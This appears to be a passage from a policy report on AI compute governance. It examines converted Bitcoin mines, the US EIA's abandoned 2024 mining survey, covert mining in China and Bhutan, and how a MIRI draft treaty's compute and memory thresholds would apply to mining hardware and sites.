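Core Scientific now has customers besides CoreWeave. In July 2026, it announced 15-year agreements with the chipmaker AMD for about 530 MW at five sites, worth more than $14 billion. That brought its total leased capacity to about 1,100 MW. Its whole portfolio offered only 920 MW at the end of 2025, so at least a sixth of the leased capacity must come from expansion rather than the existing mines. Core Scientific plans to expand its site in Muskogee, Oklahoma, from 100 MW of grid capacity to 1,500 MW.

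Other miners have signed contracts of similar size. Galaxy Digital bought the Helios mine in West Texas in December 2022 and has since leased all 800 MW of its approved power, including 526 MW for computers, to CoreWeave. IREN, which mined Bitcoin at Childress, Texas, agreed in November 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing from about 200 MW of NVIDIA chips there. The following month, Hut 8 leased a campus in Louisiana to the AI cloud company Fluidstack, which will use it to serve Anthropic.

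| Miner and customer | Power for computers | Length | Announced value | Value per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific and CoreWeave | 590 MW | 12 years | $10.2 billion | $1.4 million |
| Core Scientific and AMD | 530 MW | 15 years | over $14 billion | $1.8 million |
| Hut 8 and Fluidstack | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | $1.9 million |
| IREN and Microsoft | 200 MW | 5 years | $9.7 billion | $9.7 million |

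IREN earns far more per megawatt because it must buy the chips, while the other contracts in the table cover buildings and power. The difference again shows how much of the cost comes from hardware that a mine lacks.

Not all of these deals involve a former mine. Hut 8's Louisiana campus is a new site, and even at Helios and Childress, much of the construction is new. Press reports about "Bitcoin miners moving into AI" tend to add up all the deals the companies have signed, which overstates how many mines have become data centers. Capacity in use is also much smaller than capacity under contract. Core Scientific was billing for 485 MW in the third quarter of 2026, less than half of what it had leased.

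If conversion left the same fraction of power for computers as it does at Core Scientific, the 10,275 MW of American mines with known power figures would provide about 6,600 MW, enough for 5.1 million H100s. Those chips would have a third of the computing speed that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026. At $5.5 million to $10 million per megawatt, the building work would cost $36 billion to $66 billion, excluding chips.

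Miners will have to borrow most of that. Core Scientific raised almost $4.3 billion in new debt in the first half of 2026 and used $1 billion of it to pay off older debt. Lenders want long contracts with financially sound customers, and until the AMD deal, all of Core Scientific's colocation income came from CoreWeave, which lost $863 million in 2024. If demand for AI computing fell, many planned conversions would stop halfway. A verifier would then find sites with enlarged substations, half-finished halls and owners looking for a buyer.

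### Does a mine save years?

In 2024, Core Scientific's chief executive, Adam Sullivan, promised "a much shorter time to power than greenfield data center projects", which are built on undeveloped sites. He has a strong case on the wait for grid power. Utilities have begun requiring large deposits and minimum payments before they reserve power, partly to deter companies from claiming capacity they may never use. In Texas, a 2025 law makes customers above 75 MW contribute to the cost of new transmission lines, and facilities that connect after the end of that year must let the grid operator switch them off remotely. A mine that is already connected has passed most of these obstacles.

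Sceptics can point to nearly everything else on the site. Gagnon wanted to tear the buildings down. Core Scientific initially left out more than 40% of its power because of location, and it delivered its first 200 MW most of a year late, even though it had the land, the electricity and a customer who paid for the work. Denton supports Sullivan's view of the grid, but it also supports the sceptics' view of construction, because rebuilding the mine took about as long as building a new data center would have.

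How much a state would gain from converting a mine depends on how scarce power is in that country. An American company may wait years for a connection because others are ahead of it and the utility has to treat them fairly. A government can order its utility to serve a favored site first, but it would still need time to build the lines and the substation. If it used an existing mine, it could skip that work and start on the halls at once. It could also make do with less backup power than CoreWeave requires, since a training run can restart from a checkpoint after an outage. Generators are among the easiest signs of a conversion to see from above, but a state's converted site might not have them, so a verifier should not assume that a site without generators is still only a mine.

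## The US government's attempt to count its mines

A verifier worried about converted mines would first need a list of mines. The United States should be one of the easier countries to compile one for, because mining is legal there, the largest miners publish their capacity for investors, and a trade press follows them closely. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried to do this in early 2024. It estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity, but its attempt to get better figures failed after five weeks.

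### Working down from the hash rate

EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) uses two methods. The top-down method converts Bitcoin's hash rate into electricity, which requires two further numbers:

power = hash rate × energy per hash × PUE

The energy per hash is hard to estimate because nobody knows which machines miners are running. The Congressional Research Service quotes figures of 98 joules per trillion hashes for an Antminer S9 and about 21 for an S19 XP Hyd. A network of S9s would therefore use nearly five times as much electricity as an equally fast network of the newer machines.

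EIA took its figures from an index maintained by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The index assumes that miners don't run machines at a loss, which rules out the oldest hardware. Its lower bound assumes efficient machines and a PUE of 1.01, and its upper bound assumes the less efficient machines that still make money and a PUE of 1.20. For 2023, this put worldwide electricity use at 67 to 240 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), with a best guess of 120.

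EIA then assumed that 38% of this mining took place in the United States, which gave an estimate of 25 to 91 TWh. That was 0.6% to 2.3% of the 3,900 TWh the country used that year.

The 38% US share that EIA used was two years old. It was Cambridge's most recent published figure, for January 2022, and the share had been only 3.4% in January 2020. EIA held the share fixed, so its range reflects only uncertainty about the machines and understates the total uncertainty. In a later Cambridge survey covering 2024, the United States accounted for 75% of the power that miners reported using, but the respondents represented only about half of Bitcoin's hash rate, and American companies may have been more likely to answer.

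The top-down method is of limited use to a verifier because it cannot locate individual mines. It also misses sites converted to AI, since AI chips add nothing to Bitcoin's hash rate.

### Working up from named sites

For the bottom-up method, EIA's staff searched trade publications, company accounts, news articles and the replies that mining companies had sent to members of Congress in 2022. They identified 137 mines and found power figures for 101 of them, totaling 10,275 MW. The agency had both the capacity and the location needed for mapping for only 52 mines. Texas, Georgia and New York had the most.

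The 10,275 MW equals 2.3% of average US power demand. That percentage matches the top of the other range only by coincidence, because it assumes that every mine runs at full power all year. EIA guessed from a few mines' information that 80% of full power was more realistic.

| Estimate for 2023 | Electricity | Share of US use |
|---|---|---|
| From the hash rate, lower bound | 25 TWh | 0.6% |
| From the hash rate, Cambridge's best guess | 46 TWh | 1.2% |
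| From the hash rate, upper bound | 91 TWh | 2.3% |
| From named sites, at 80% of capacity | 70 TWh | 1.8% |

The two methods agree only loosely. The site count leaves out the mines that EIA never found and the 36 mines without a capacity figure. If those 36 were as large on average as the others, they would add about 3,700 MW, but they are probably smaller, because companies and journalists write more about large mines.

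Part B of EIA's *Supporting Statement*, which the agency filed to justify a survey of miners, lists 82 companies with about 150 facilities but does not estimate how complete the list is. The 25 largest companies held about 95% of the capacity EIA had identified. If the same share applies to the 10,275 MW, the other 57 companies had about 500 MW in total, or an average of 9 MW each. At Core Scientific's ratio of grid power to usable power, a converted 9 MW mine could run about 4,500 H100s.

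Some mines also get electricity without drawing on the grid. EIA could track five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania because nearly every American power plant must report its output. Their combined generation rose sharply from 2021, when miners moved in, and the plants used a growing share of it on site. But EIA only knew which plants to look at from press articles and company reports. In New York, a draft state review found 11 mining operators who would use about 7.7 TWh a year if they ran constantly. About a fifth of that would come from generators at the mines, so a verifier relying on grid records would miss it.

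A list of mines also goes out of date quickly, because miners often stack their machines in shipping containers, which they can truck to wherever power is cheapest.

The government can overlook mining projects even in sensitive places. MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought land for a mine near Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments received no filing about the purchase until after it had investigated. The committee investigated because of a public tip, reportedly from a team at Microsoft. President Biden blocked the project in May 2024.

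### Five weeks of compulsory reporting

EIA already knew that relying on voluntary responses did not work. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* describes an earlier voluntary pilot study in which EIA approached 50 data centers and received nine responses. For the mines, the agency wanted to conduct a compulsory survey quickly.

Federal agencies normally have to invite public comment before they send out a new form. On 24 January 2024, EIA asked the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves such forms, for emergency permission to skip that step. The office agreed two days later and approved the survey until the end of July.

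The 82 companies would have to report every month, and EIA warned that those that didn't might face criminal fines and civil penalties. For each mine, the agency wanted the address and coordinates, the total electricity use, the percentage used for mining, and the names of the main suppliers, according to The Energy Mag's *What the US Wants to Know Exactly in the Bitcoin Mining Survey* (2024). Part A of EIA's *Supporting Statement* also lists the number and age of the machines and their hash rate. EIA thought the form would take each company half an hour a month.

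A verifier would want almost exactly these data. The percentage used for mining matters most, because the remainder could be going to other computers.

On 22 February, the day before the first deadline, the mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in federal court in Waco, Texas. They argued that EIA had not met the legal conditions for an emergency survey. The council also objected that EIA asked for proprietary information in some questions, Utility Dive reported. The next day, the judge granted a temporary restraining order that barred EIA from collecting the data and from sharing any it had already received.

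EIA withdrew the survey on 26 February. In the settlement of 1 March (*Notice of Agreement*, 2024), it promised to destroy everything it had received and to allow 60 days of public comment on any new proposal. The government also paid $2,199.45 toward the plaintiffs' legal costs.

The case ended without a final ruling. The miners had blocked only the faster procedure, and the settlement left EIA free to run a compulsory survey of miners through the ordinary one. Still, two plaintiffs had stopped a national count in a few days, even though the form took half an hour to complete and involved no inspectors. A government that signed an agreement on AI training would need to pass the reporting law before the first deadline, or its own courts could delay the count.

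### From mines to data centers

EIA planned to propose a new mining survey later in 2024. The Congressional Research Service found that it had made no further attempt by April 2026, so the 2024 list was still the government's best count of individual mines. A Department of Energy study estimated that US mining used roughly 25 to 100 TWh of electricity in 2024, a slightly wider range than EIA's, and relied on the same Cambridge index.

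The agency had meanwhile turned its attention to AI. In March, it launched voluntary pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington State, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 operators (EIA, 2026). In an April reply to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the agency said it planned a compulsory national survey after evaluating the pilots (EIA, 2026).

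EIA published the proposal on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 respondents and wants to start the survey in 2027, but that the notice does not state whether they would have to answer. Several other measures were in progress at the same time. The table draws partly on 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the American rules.

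| Measure | Coverage | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EIA's annual data center survey | Data centers with at least 1 MW of computing equipment | Open for comment until 26 January 2027 |
| New questions on an existing EIA electricity form | Sites with computing loads | Congress passed the bill on 1 December |
| Registry of large electricity users | Customers of 50 MW or more | Federal energy regulators have approved it |
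| Grid reliability standards | Computing loads of 50 MW or more, connected at 100 kilovolts or above | Awaiting a decision by the same regulators |

The reliability standards explicitly cover mines as well as AI data centers, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. EIA's survey may not cover mines. It defines a data center as a building, or a separate part of one, that houses servers, storage and network equipment, and a mine owner could argue that a shed full of ASICs does not fit this definition. If so, EIA would list a mine only after its owner converted it and declared the conversion, which the operator of a covert program would not do.

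Large projects could fall below the 50 MW thresholds. At Core Scientific's ratio, a mine just under the limit could power 25,000 H100s, about 50% more than Meta used to train Llama 3. The 1 MW threshold is much better because a megawatt of computing equipment amounts to fewer than 800 H100s.

A confidentiality law would also keep site-level data from the data center survey out of a verifier's hands unless Congress changed it. EIA would collect the answers under this 2018 law, which restricts them to statistical use, and would publish only totals. For the abandoned mining survey, EIA had reserved the right to pass company data to other agencies, including for law enforcement. The stricter terms probably make companies more willing to answer.

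Texas has another source of information because its grid operator, ERCOT, reviews requests from new users above 75 MW. By December 2025 it was tracking requests for about 226,000 MW, of which roughly 73% were for data centers and 9% for mines. These categories describe what the applicants intended to build, and such plans can change quickly, as they did at Core Scientific's sites.

### Rockdale from orbit

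Satellites can find a large mine without its owner's help. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels. SatVu could pick out transformers, electrical yards and warm chillers on the roofs, and could tell which parts of the site were running and which were idle.

SatVu did not name the mine. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025) notes that Riot has a mine in Rockdale, which it describes as the largest in the country, at 700 MW. That is probably the mine SatVu meant, though EIA counted two large mines at Rockdale, both on the site of a former aluminum smelter.

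SatVu described the image as near-real-time, but it was probably two years old. SatVu's only thermal satellite had failed in December 2023, and the company did not plan to launch a replacement until 2026. Thermal images this sharp were therefore scarce, and a verifier could not have relied on getting one of a given mine in a given month.

An ordinary satellite photograph can show that a hall exists, and a thermal image can show that something inside it is using power, which would help a verifier challenge an owner's claim that the hall is empty. Several images taken over time can also give a rough idea of how a site is growing.

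Thermal imagery does not help identify the computers, because 50 MW of mining ASICs warm the cooling equipment about as much as 50 MW of AI chips. The roof also hides the machines, and each pixel covers 12 square meters of it, too large an area to distinguish one machine from another.

Outdoor cooling equipment, like the chillers at Rockdale, is one of the more visible signs of an AI conversion, but some mining machines, such as the S19 XP Hyd, are water-cooled too. A verifier who treated every chiller as evidence of AI would raise false alarms at ordinary mines. New cooling equipment at a mine that previously used fans is a better clue, though the owner may have bought water-cooled ASICs.

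### Comparing power with hashes

EIA's abandoned form would have allowed a better test, because it covered both a mine's electricity and its hash rate. An Antminer S21 uses 17.5 joules per trillion hashes. If 100 MW reaches a hall full of them, they should produce

100 million watts ÷ 17.5 joules per trillion hashes ≈ 5.7 million trillion hashes per second

or 5.7 EH/s. If the owner reported only 3 EH/s, something other than S21s would be using almost half of the power.

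A low hash rate can have an innocent explanation, such as old machines. A hall of old S9s would produce only about 1 EH/s from 100 MW. EIA's questions about the number and age of the machines would have helped show whether this was the explanation, but the owner would have supplied the answers.

A verifier could check the hash rate against the shares that the owner's mining pool recorded. Those records prove that someone did the work, but not where the machines were. To connect the hashes to a particular building, an inspector would still have to go inside and look at the machines.

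## Mines kept hidden in China and Bhutan

Unlike most American mine owners, Chinese miners have had a reason to hide since 2021, when their government banned mining. They still appear to run more than a tenth of the Bitcoin network. Bhutan's government ran its own mines for years without telling the public.

### The ban of 2021

China's share of Bitcoin's hash rate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the ban, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. The government announced a crackdown in May 2021, and regions with cheap power began closing mines. In Xinjiang, the prefecture of Changji ordered the companies in one popular mining area to shut down, according to Forkast's *China’s Xinjiang and Qinghai regions ban cryptocurrency mining*. A blanket national ban followed in September. The state planning agency told local officials to investigate abnormal power use,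 call in miners' loans and end their tax breaks, Fortune (2021) reported.

Many miners did stop. The global hash rate fell by 38% in June 2021, which Cambridge Judge Business School notes was roughly China's share before the crackdown. Miners could not have caused this fall by disguising their location, because anyone can calculate the global hash rate from the blocks without knowing where the machines are.

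What happened next is less clear. China's reported share was practically zero in July and August, then jumped above 20% in September.

| Date | China's estimated share | Hash rate | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | no figure | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | about 0% | about 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 EH/s | Cambridge |
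| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Hashrate Index |

Mining in China has grown since 2021, even though the country's share of the network has fallen. The whole network has grown so much that China's 12.2% in 2026 was nearly four times as much computing as its 22.3% in September 2021.

### Miners who seemed to be elsewhere

Cambridge bases its estimates on country totals from four mining pools, which locate their members roughly by internet address. A miner who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy appears to be wherever the proxy is. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) lists Germany with 3.06% of the reported hash rate in January 2022 and Ireland with 1.97%, although the Cambridge researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

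They doubted that China's comeback was as sudden as it looked, since nobody could have found or built hidden sites for 30 EH/s in a month. If every machine had been an Antminer S19, a common model of the time that makes about 95 trillion tries per second, there would have been 320,000 of them, drawing a gigawatt. The researchers thought it more likely that many miners had carried on through the summer behind foreign proxies and switched to Chinese ones when they felt safer. (A nearby proxy pays better, because a block that reaches the network late may earn nothing.)

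Cambridge's numbers support this explanation. They imply that the global hash rate rose by about 16 EH/s, from 121 in August to 137 in September. China's reported hash rate rose by 30 EH/s over the same month, so the reported rate for the rest of the world must have fallen by about 14, even though miners were rebuilding abroad. Unless those machines moved to China within weeks, nearly half of the mining that reappeared in China's figures in September had been running there all along.

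Some of the hidden Chinese hashrate had probably been counted as American. The United States had 27.7% of the global total in September, or about 38 EH/s, according to South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. That was down from 43 EH/s in August, but by January the American figure was 71. A verifier who relied on the August data would have concluded that the ban had worked completely, while machines drawing perhaps half a gigawatt were still running.

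The later estimates use more kinds of evidence. Hashrate Index, which belongs to the mining services company Luxor, combines pool data with data on the ASIC trade and the spread of particular firmware (the software built into the machines), according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). A VPN does not disguise a sale, but sales data show only where a machine was bought, and a dealer can ship it abroad.

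Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's hashrate at about 145 EH/s in the last quarter of 2025. The analytics firm CryptoQuant estimated China's share of world capacity at 15% to 20%, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Neither estimate breaks the total down by province or site.

Producing 145 EH/s takes about 2.5 gigawatts with the efficient S21 and nearly 5 gigawatts with the S19. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts to 10,000 H100-equivalents, that would power 2.5 to 5 million H100-equivalents. Illegal mining has therefore been using as much electricity as some of the largest AI projects. But it is spread over an unknown number of sites, and many people in China clearly know about it.

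### How officials found mines

Officials were still finding mines after several rounds of crackdowns, but some of the seizures they announced were small compared with what remained. Forkast's *China seizes over 3,500 Bitcoin mining rigs, hikes electricity rates* lists 2,957 machines in Dongguan and 554 in Yunfu, in the southern province of Guangdong, and just over 60 in Mudanjiang, in the northeast. Even if all of them were S19s, they made up only about 1% of the hash rate that Cambridge estimated was in China that September. The Dongguan machines would have drawn less than 10 megawatts in total.

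Officials also penalized electricity suppliers. In May 2022, a branch of the National Energy Administration fined a hydropower plant in Hubei 43,493 yuan (about $6,500) for selling power to miners and confiscated the 21,747 yuan it had earned, Forkast reported. At an assumed price of 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, those earnings would have paid for about 72,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run some 30 S19s for a month. The authorities could evidently find very small mines by examining a generator's sales. Grid records might not have helped because, according to the Cambridge researchers, miners avoided the ban mainly by using off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

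A much larger case followed in Xinjiang in March 2026, when a producer of polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels, was fined more than 100 million yuan (about $14.5 million) for illegally supplying electricity to bitcoin miners, according to MEXC's *China fines polysilicon producer $14.5M for illegally powering bitcoin mining operations* (2026), a news story reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange. Some energy-intensive companies there buy electricity at low industrial prices and secretly resell it. Polysilicon plants can use hundreds of megawatts around the clock, so high, constant consumption alone would not reveal mining. Comparing a factory's electricity use with its output would be a better check.

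Sales of mining machines were another clue to hidden mining in China. Canaan, the second-largest maker of Bitcoin machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, Reuters found in company filings. An unnamed source put the share above half in the second quarter of 2025. Canaan partly attributed the increase to American tariffs and the price of bitcoin, and pointed out that China had banned mining but not making or selling mining machines. The filings do not show where Chinese customers installed the machines.

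### Tolerance, and the inspections of December 2025

Mining survived largely because it was useful to local people. A miner in Xinjiang, who gave only the name Wang, told Reuters that much of the region's power can't be sent elsewhere, so people use it for mining. A source at a machine maker attributed mining's survival to a surplus of electricity and computing capacity, which arose because indebted local governments had built too many data centers. Harper, whose 2022 forecast for Ethereum's graphics cards is discussed above, adds that miners close to the Communist Party received favorable treatment.

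Miners in remote parts of Xinjiang could apparently operate as long as they kept quiet, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025). *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) reports that the authorities began investigating operators who had promoted their mines on social media, including TikTok and Rednote, and that many other miners then shut down voluntarily. If that account is right, the miners' own advertising prompted this round of enforcement, rather than suspicious electricity use.

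Estimates of the shutdown's size differ by a factor of five. On 15 December, Jack Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, said that the network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day and that at least 400,000 machines were off. An industry source gave Harper the same figure for the lost hash rate. Using the S19 as a typical machine, Harper estimated that the shutdown had freed 1.3 to 1.63 gigawatts of power.

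These figures are hard to reconcile. Four hundred thousand S19s would produce only 38 EH/s. For the same number of machines to reach 100 EH/s, each would have to make 250 trillion tries per second, more than an S21 does. Some water-cooled models are that fast, and Harper's source mentioned water-cooled machines in the region, but if the mines used those, the power estimate should not be based on the S19.

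TheEnergyMag checked the claim against the hash rates that individual pools reported. Foundry and Luxor, which mainly serve North America, fell the most, losing about 200 EH/s between them. A cold snap had led American miners to cut their power use that same weekend. Pools with Chinese origins lost about 100 EH/s, but they have members in many countries, and most had recovered by 17 December. Of these, only SpiderPool stayed well below its earlier level, by about 20 EH/s. TheEnergyMag considered that figure a more realistic estimate of the lasting shutdown, though some miners may have switched off during the inspections and later returned.

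Later data support the lower figure. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) put China at 115 EH/s in June 2026, down from 145 in late 2025, and linked the decline over the past year to enforcement in Xinjiang. The whole network was also shrinking because mining paid so poorly. If China's hashrate had fallen at the same rate as the rest of the network's, it would have been about 132 EH/s, so enforcement may account for about 17 EH/s of the decline. That is close to SpiderPool's loss, but both figures depend on uncertain location data.

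Other currencies may have lost a larger share of their hash rate than Bitcoin did. Litecoin, an older proof-of-work coin mined with its own kind of ASIC, lost about a fifth of its hash rate on the Monday of the Bitcoin dip and had not recovered three days later.

In February 2026, eight government bodies replaced the 2021 rules with a new notice. It largely continues the old policy of finding and closing existing mines and preventing new ones, according to *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* (廖 and 夏, 2026), a law firm's commentary. According to MEXC's story, provincial governments are now fully responsible for closing the mines in their regions, and manufacturers may no longer sell mining machines within China. Xinjiang's officials also plan to inspect industrial parks and data centers for mines. A treaty's inspectors, looking for AI chips inside mines, would likewise have to get into the buildings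 and identify the machines.

China's central government could order inspections anywhere, punish power suppliers and question staff, but it had not ended mining by the middle of 2026. A foreign verifier would have none of these powers unless an agreement granted them. However, the Chinese authorities tolerated mining in some places and had little reason to find every machine, so its survival is better evidence of their priorities than of the limits of detection.

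### Bhutan's own mines

A government can also ban mining while running mines itself. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet its estimated hash rate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. Philpot quotes a Venezuela specialist who says the state runs the overwhelming majority of the country's mines. The ban serves to keep private miners off the residential grid.

Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom of fewer than 800,000 people, kept its own mines out of public view, although it had not banned mining. Its sovereign wealth fund, Druk Holding and Investments, mined bitcoin with the country's hydropower. This became public because two American cryptocurrency lenders, BlockFi and Celsius, went bankrupt in 2022 and their court filings named the fund as a customer. BlockFi was pursuing the fund over a $30 million loan.

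Forbes reported the connection in April 2023. The fund then told a local newspaper that it had started mining when a bitcoin cost about $5,000, which suggests spring 2019. The mines had therefore operated for about four years before the public learned of them.

Forbes found a second clue in trade data, which showed that Bhutan imported about $140 million worth of processing units in 2022, nearly 5% of its annual economic output. If nearly all of these were Bitcoin machines, the money would have bought roughly 1.6 to 7 EH/s of computing power, because prices fell that year from around $90 per trillion hashes per second to around $20. Supplying that much computing power with machines as efficient as the S19 would take about 50 to 240 megawatts.

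Later in 2023, Forbes located four mines using satellite images and information from people familiar with the project. One was on a site where an education center had once been planned. The images showed long sheds, cooling equipment, transformers and power lines. These features are easy to recognize once someone suspects a mine, but no journalist had looked for them in Bhutan until the court filings gave them a reason to.

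The most reliable public capacity figures are for later mines, which Bhutan did not hide. In 2023 the fund and Bitdeer announced a partnership and built a 100 MW mine at Gedu, and they later planned another 500 MW elsewhere in the country.

In September 2024, the blockchain analysis company Arkham identified addresses holding about 13,000 of the fund's bitcoins, then worth more than $750 million. Analysts do this by tracing payments. If one transaction spends coins from several addresses, the same owner probably controls them all, and a single payment to or from a known account can identify that owner. Arkham could also see that the coins came from mining rather than purchases or police seizures.

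The ledger had recorded these payments from the start, but it contains no names or places. Forbes reported on the mines more than a year before Arkham published its finding, so the ledger helped to measure Bhutan's mining but did not expose it.

### From hidden mines to hidden training

Most of the evidence that exposed or measured the mines would be weaker for a covert AI training program, but evidence about hardware would be stronger.

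| Evidence | Use in the mining cases | For covert AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Total output on a public ledger | Showed the 38% fall in June 2021 | Nothing comparable |
| Pool records | Gave rough and sometimes false locations | Nothing comparable |
| Electricity records | Led Chinese officials to suppliers | Exist, but the state controls them |
| Hardware sales and imports | Revealed Chinese demand and Bhutan's purchases | Stronger, because few companies make AI chips |
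| Foreign creditors | Exposed Bhutan | Absent if the state pays for everything itself |
| Satellite images | Confirmed four sites in Bhutan | Useful, but a mine and an AI site can look alike |
| Talk by insiders | Drew attention to mines in Xinjiang | Possible, though secrecy would be stricter |

The biggest problem for a verifier of AI training would be the lack of a public record of total computing, like the one Bitcoin provides. Analysts of Chinese mining always knew how much computing the whole Bitcoin network was doing and disagreed only about where the machines were. When miners switched off for an inspection, the hash rate dropped within hours. AI developers can save a checkpoint and pause a training run without leaving any public trace, so a verifier would not know that it had stopped. The closest substitute for the global hash rate is a count of the AI chips that factories have made,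 but the Sophgo case showed that such a count may be incomplete.

A state's clearest advantage over a private miner is its control of the police and the utilities. China's miners risked being reported by meter readers and jealous neighbors, yet they kept gigawatts of mining capacity running. In a covert state program, the utility could give inspectors false records, and the police would protect the site. Bhutan comes closer to this situation because its government owned both the mines and the power stations, and the mines faced no risk of a domestic raid.

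Bhutan's four years of secrecy are weak evidence that a covert AI program would stay hidden as long. Foreign intelligence services had little reason to care whether Bhutan mined bitcoin or whether Xinjiang enforced a domestic ban. They would care a great deal about secret AI training, and they can intercept communications, recruit insiders and direct satellites to photograph sites, which Forbes and the Cambridge researchers could not.

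Size and layout would also make a covert AI program harder to hide than a mine. Miners can divide a gigawatt among hundreds of small sites. Splitting up a training run is much harder with today's methods, so an AI program would do better with tens of megawatts at one site or fast links between a few sites. It would also need chips that few companies make, whereas China's miners could buy ASICs openly from Canaan until the new rules. A few technicians can keep a mine running, but training a leading model takes specialists, whose former colleagues may notice their silence.

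But a covert program would not need to stay hidden for as long as Bhutan's mines did. By the earlier estimate, a converted 100 MW mine filled with H100s could in 90 days perform more than a third of the computation used to train Grok 4. If detection took four years, or even one, the training run would already be finished, and the state would have a model it could copy onto a few drives.

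## A draft treaty applied to mining cards and mining sites

Whether an agreement would cover old graphics cards and converted mining sites depends on its wording. One of the most detailed drafts so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would check compliance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, and they describe their numbers as best guesses.

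### The limits

The draft sets three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train a model further if it existed before the agreement.
- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as the highest of these limits. Scher and colleagues set the limits low partly because better algorithms keep making models more capable for the same amount of computation.

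Inspectors cannot tell from outside how many FLOP the chips in a building have performed, so the draft also restricts hardware. A set of AI chips must be in a declared, monitored facility if its combined speed exceeds 16 H100-equivalents or its combined memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or are in machines connected to one another at more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

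Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters and register their locations, chip types, serial numbers and interconnects. It would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days in advance.

The memory limit is a later addition, prompted by *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). That study examines the risk that training spread over many small, unregistered sites could exceed the limits, though at a cost. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles that cost.

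### How many gaming cards make a cluster

The draft does not exempt consumer hardware. It counts all GPUs as AI chips, along with other hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. A former Ethereum miner with enough cards would therefore have to register them.

Sixteen H100s have a combined speed of 15,824 trillion FLOP/s. An RTX 3080 reaches 59.5 trillion, so a collection of them exceeds the speed limit at 266 cards. Each card has 10 gigabytes of memory, so 128 cards reach the memory limit exactly and the 129th exceeds it. Those 129 cards would need 11 to 22 mining rigs, at six to twelve cards per rig.

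| Card | Cards needed to exceed the speed limit | Cards needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 (10 GB) | 266 | 129 |
| RTX 3080 refitted with 20 GB | 266 | 65 |
| RX 580 (8 GB) | 2,553 | 161 |
| CMP 170HX as sold, at its PyTorch speed | 2,512 | 161 |
| CMP 170HX with the software unlock | 98 | 21 |

The figure of 266 assumes that the card adds up its results at the precision normally used in training. But the only precision that counts in the draft's formula for processing power is that of the numbers being multiplied. Read literally, the formula would use the higher speed that NVIDIA advertises, about 119 trillion FLOP/s, so 133 cards would exceed the speed limit. The two limits would then almost coincide for this card.

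More importantly, the treaty text applies the new limit to "accelerator memory", while MIRI's announcement describes it as applying to "high-bandwidth memory", a narrower category found on AI chips and the CMP 170HX but on few gaming cards. If negotiators adopted the announcement's phrase, only the speed limit would apply to most gaming cards, including the RTX 3080.

The CMP 170HX is a problem for any register that relies on a card's advertised memory. A hundred of these cards have 800 gigabytes in total as sold, well under the limit, and 6,400 gigabytes after their owner unlocks them with free software. A verifier would have to be able to reclassify a chip when someone unlocks it, and then follow up with owners who previously had no duty to register.

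The memory limit also covers some hardware that poses very little risk. About 160 RX 580s match the speed of one H100, yet 161 of them would need a monitored facility. So would 129 gaming PCs in an internet café, because the draft counts chips in the same place as one set. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody would cross the threshold by accident, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. But old cards are much cheaper. Miners' cards were worth $360 to $1,000 each in September 2022, so 129 of them would have cost between $46,000 and $129,000.

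The draft also treats a defective chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and it bans salvaging parts without permission. A repair shop with 129 dead RTX 3080s would therefore hold a covered cluster. The rule makes sense because workshops in China already rebuild these cards with extra memory, but thousands of small businesses would have to learn about it.

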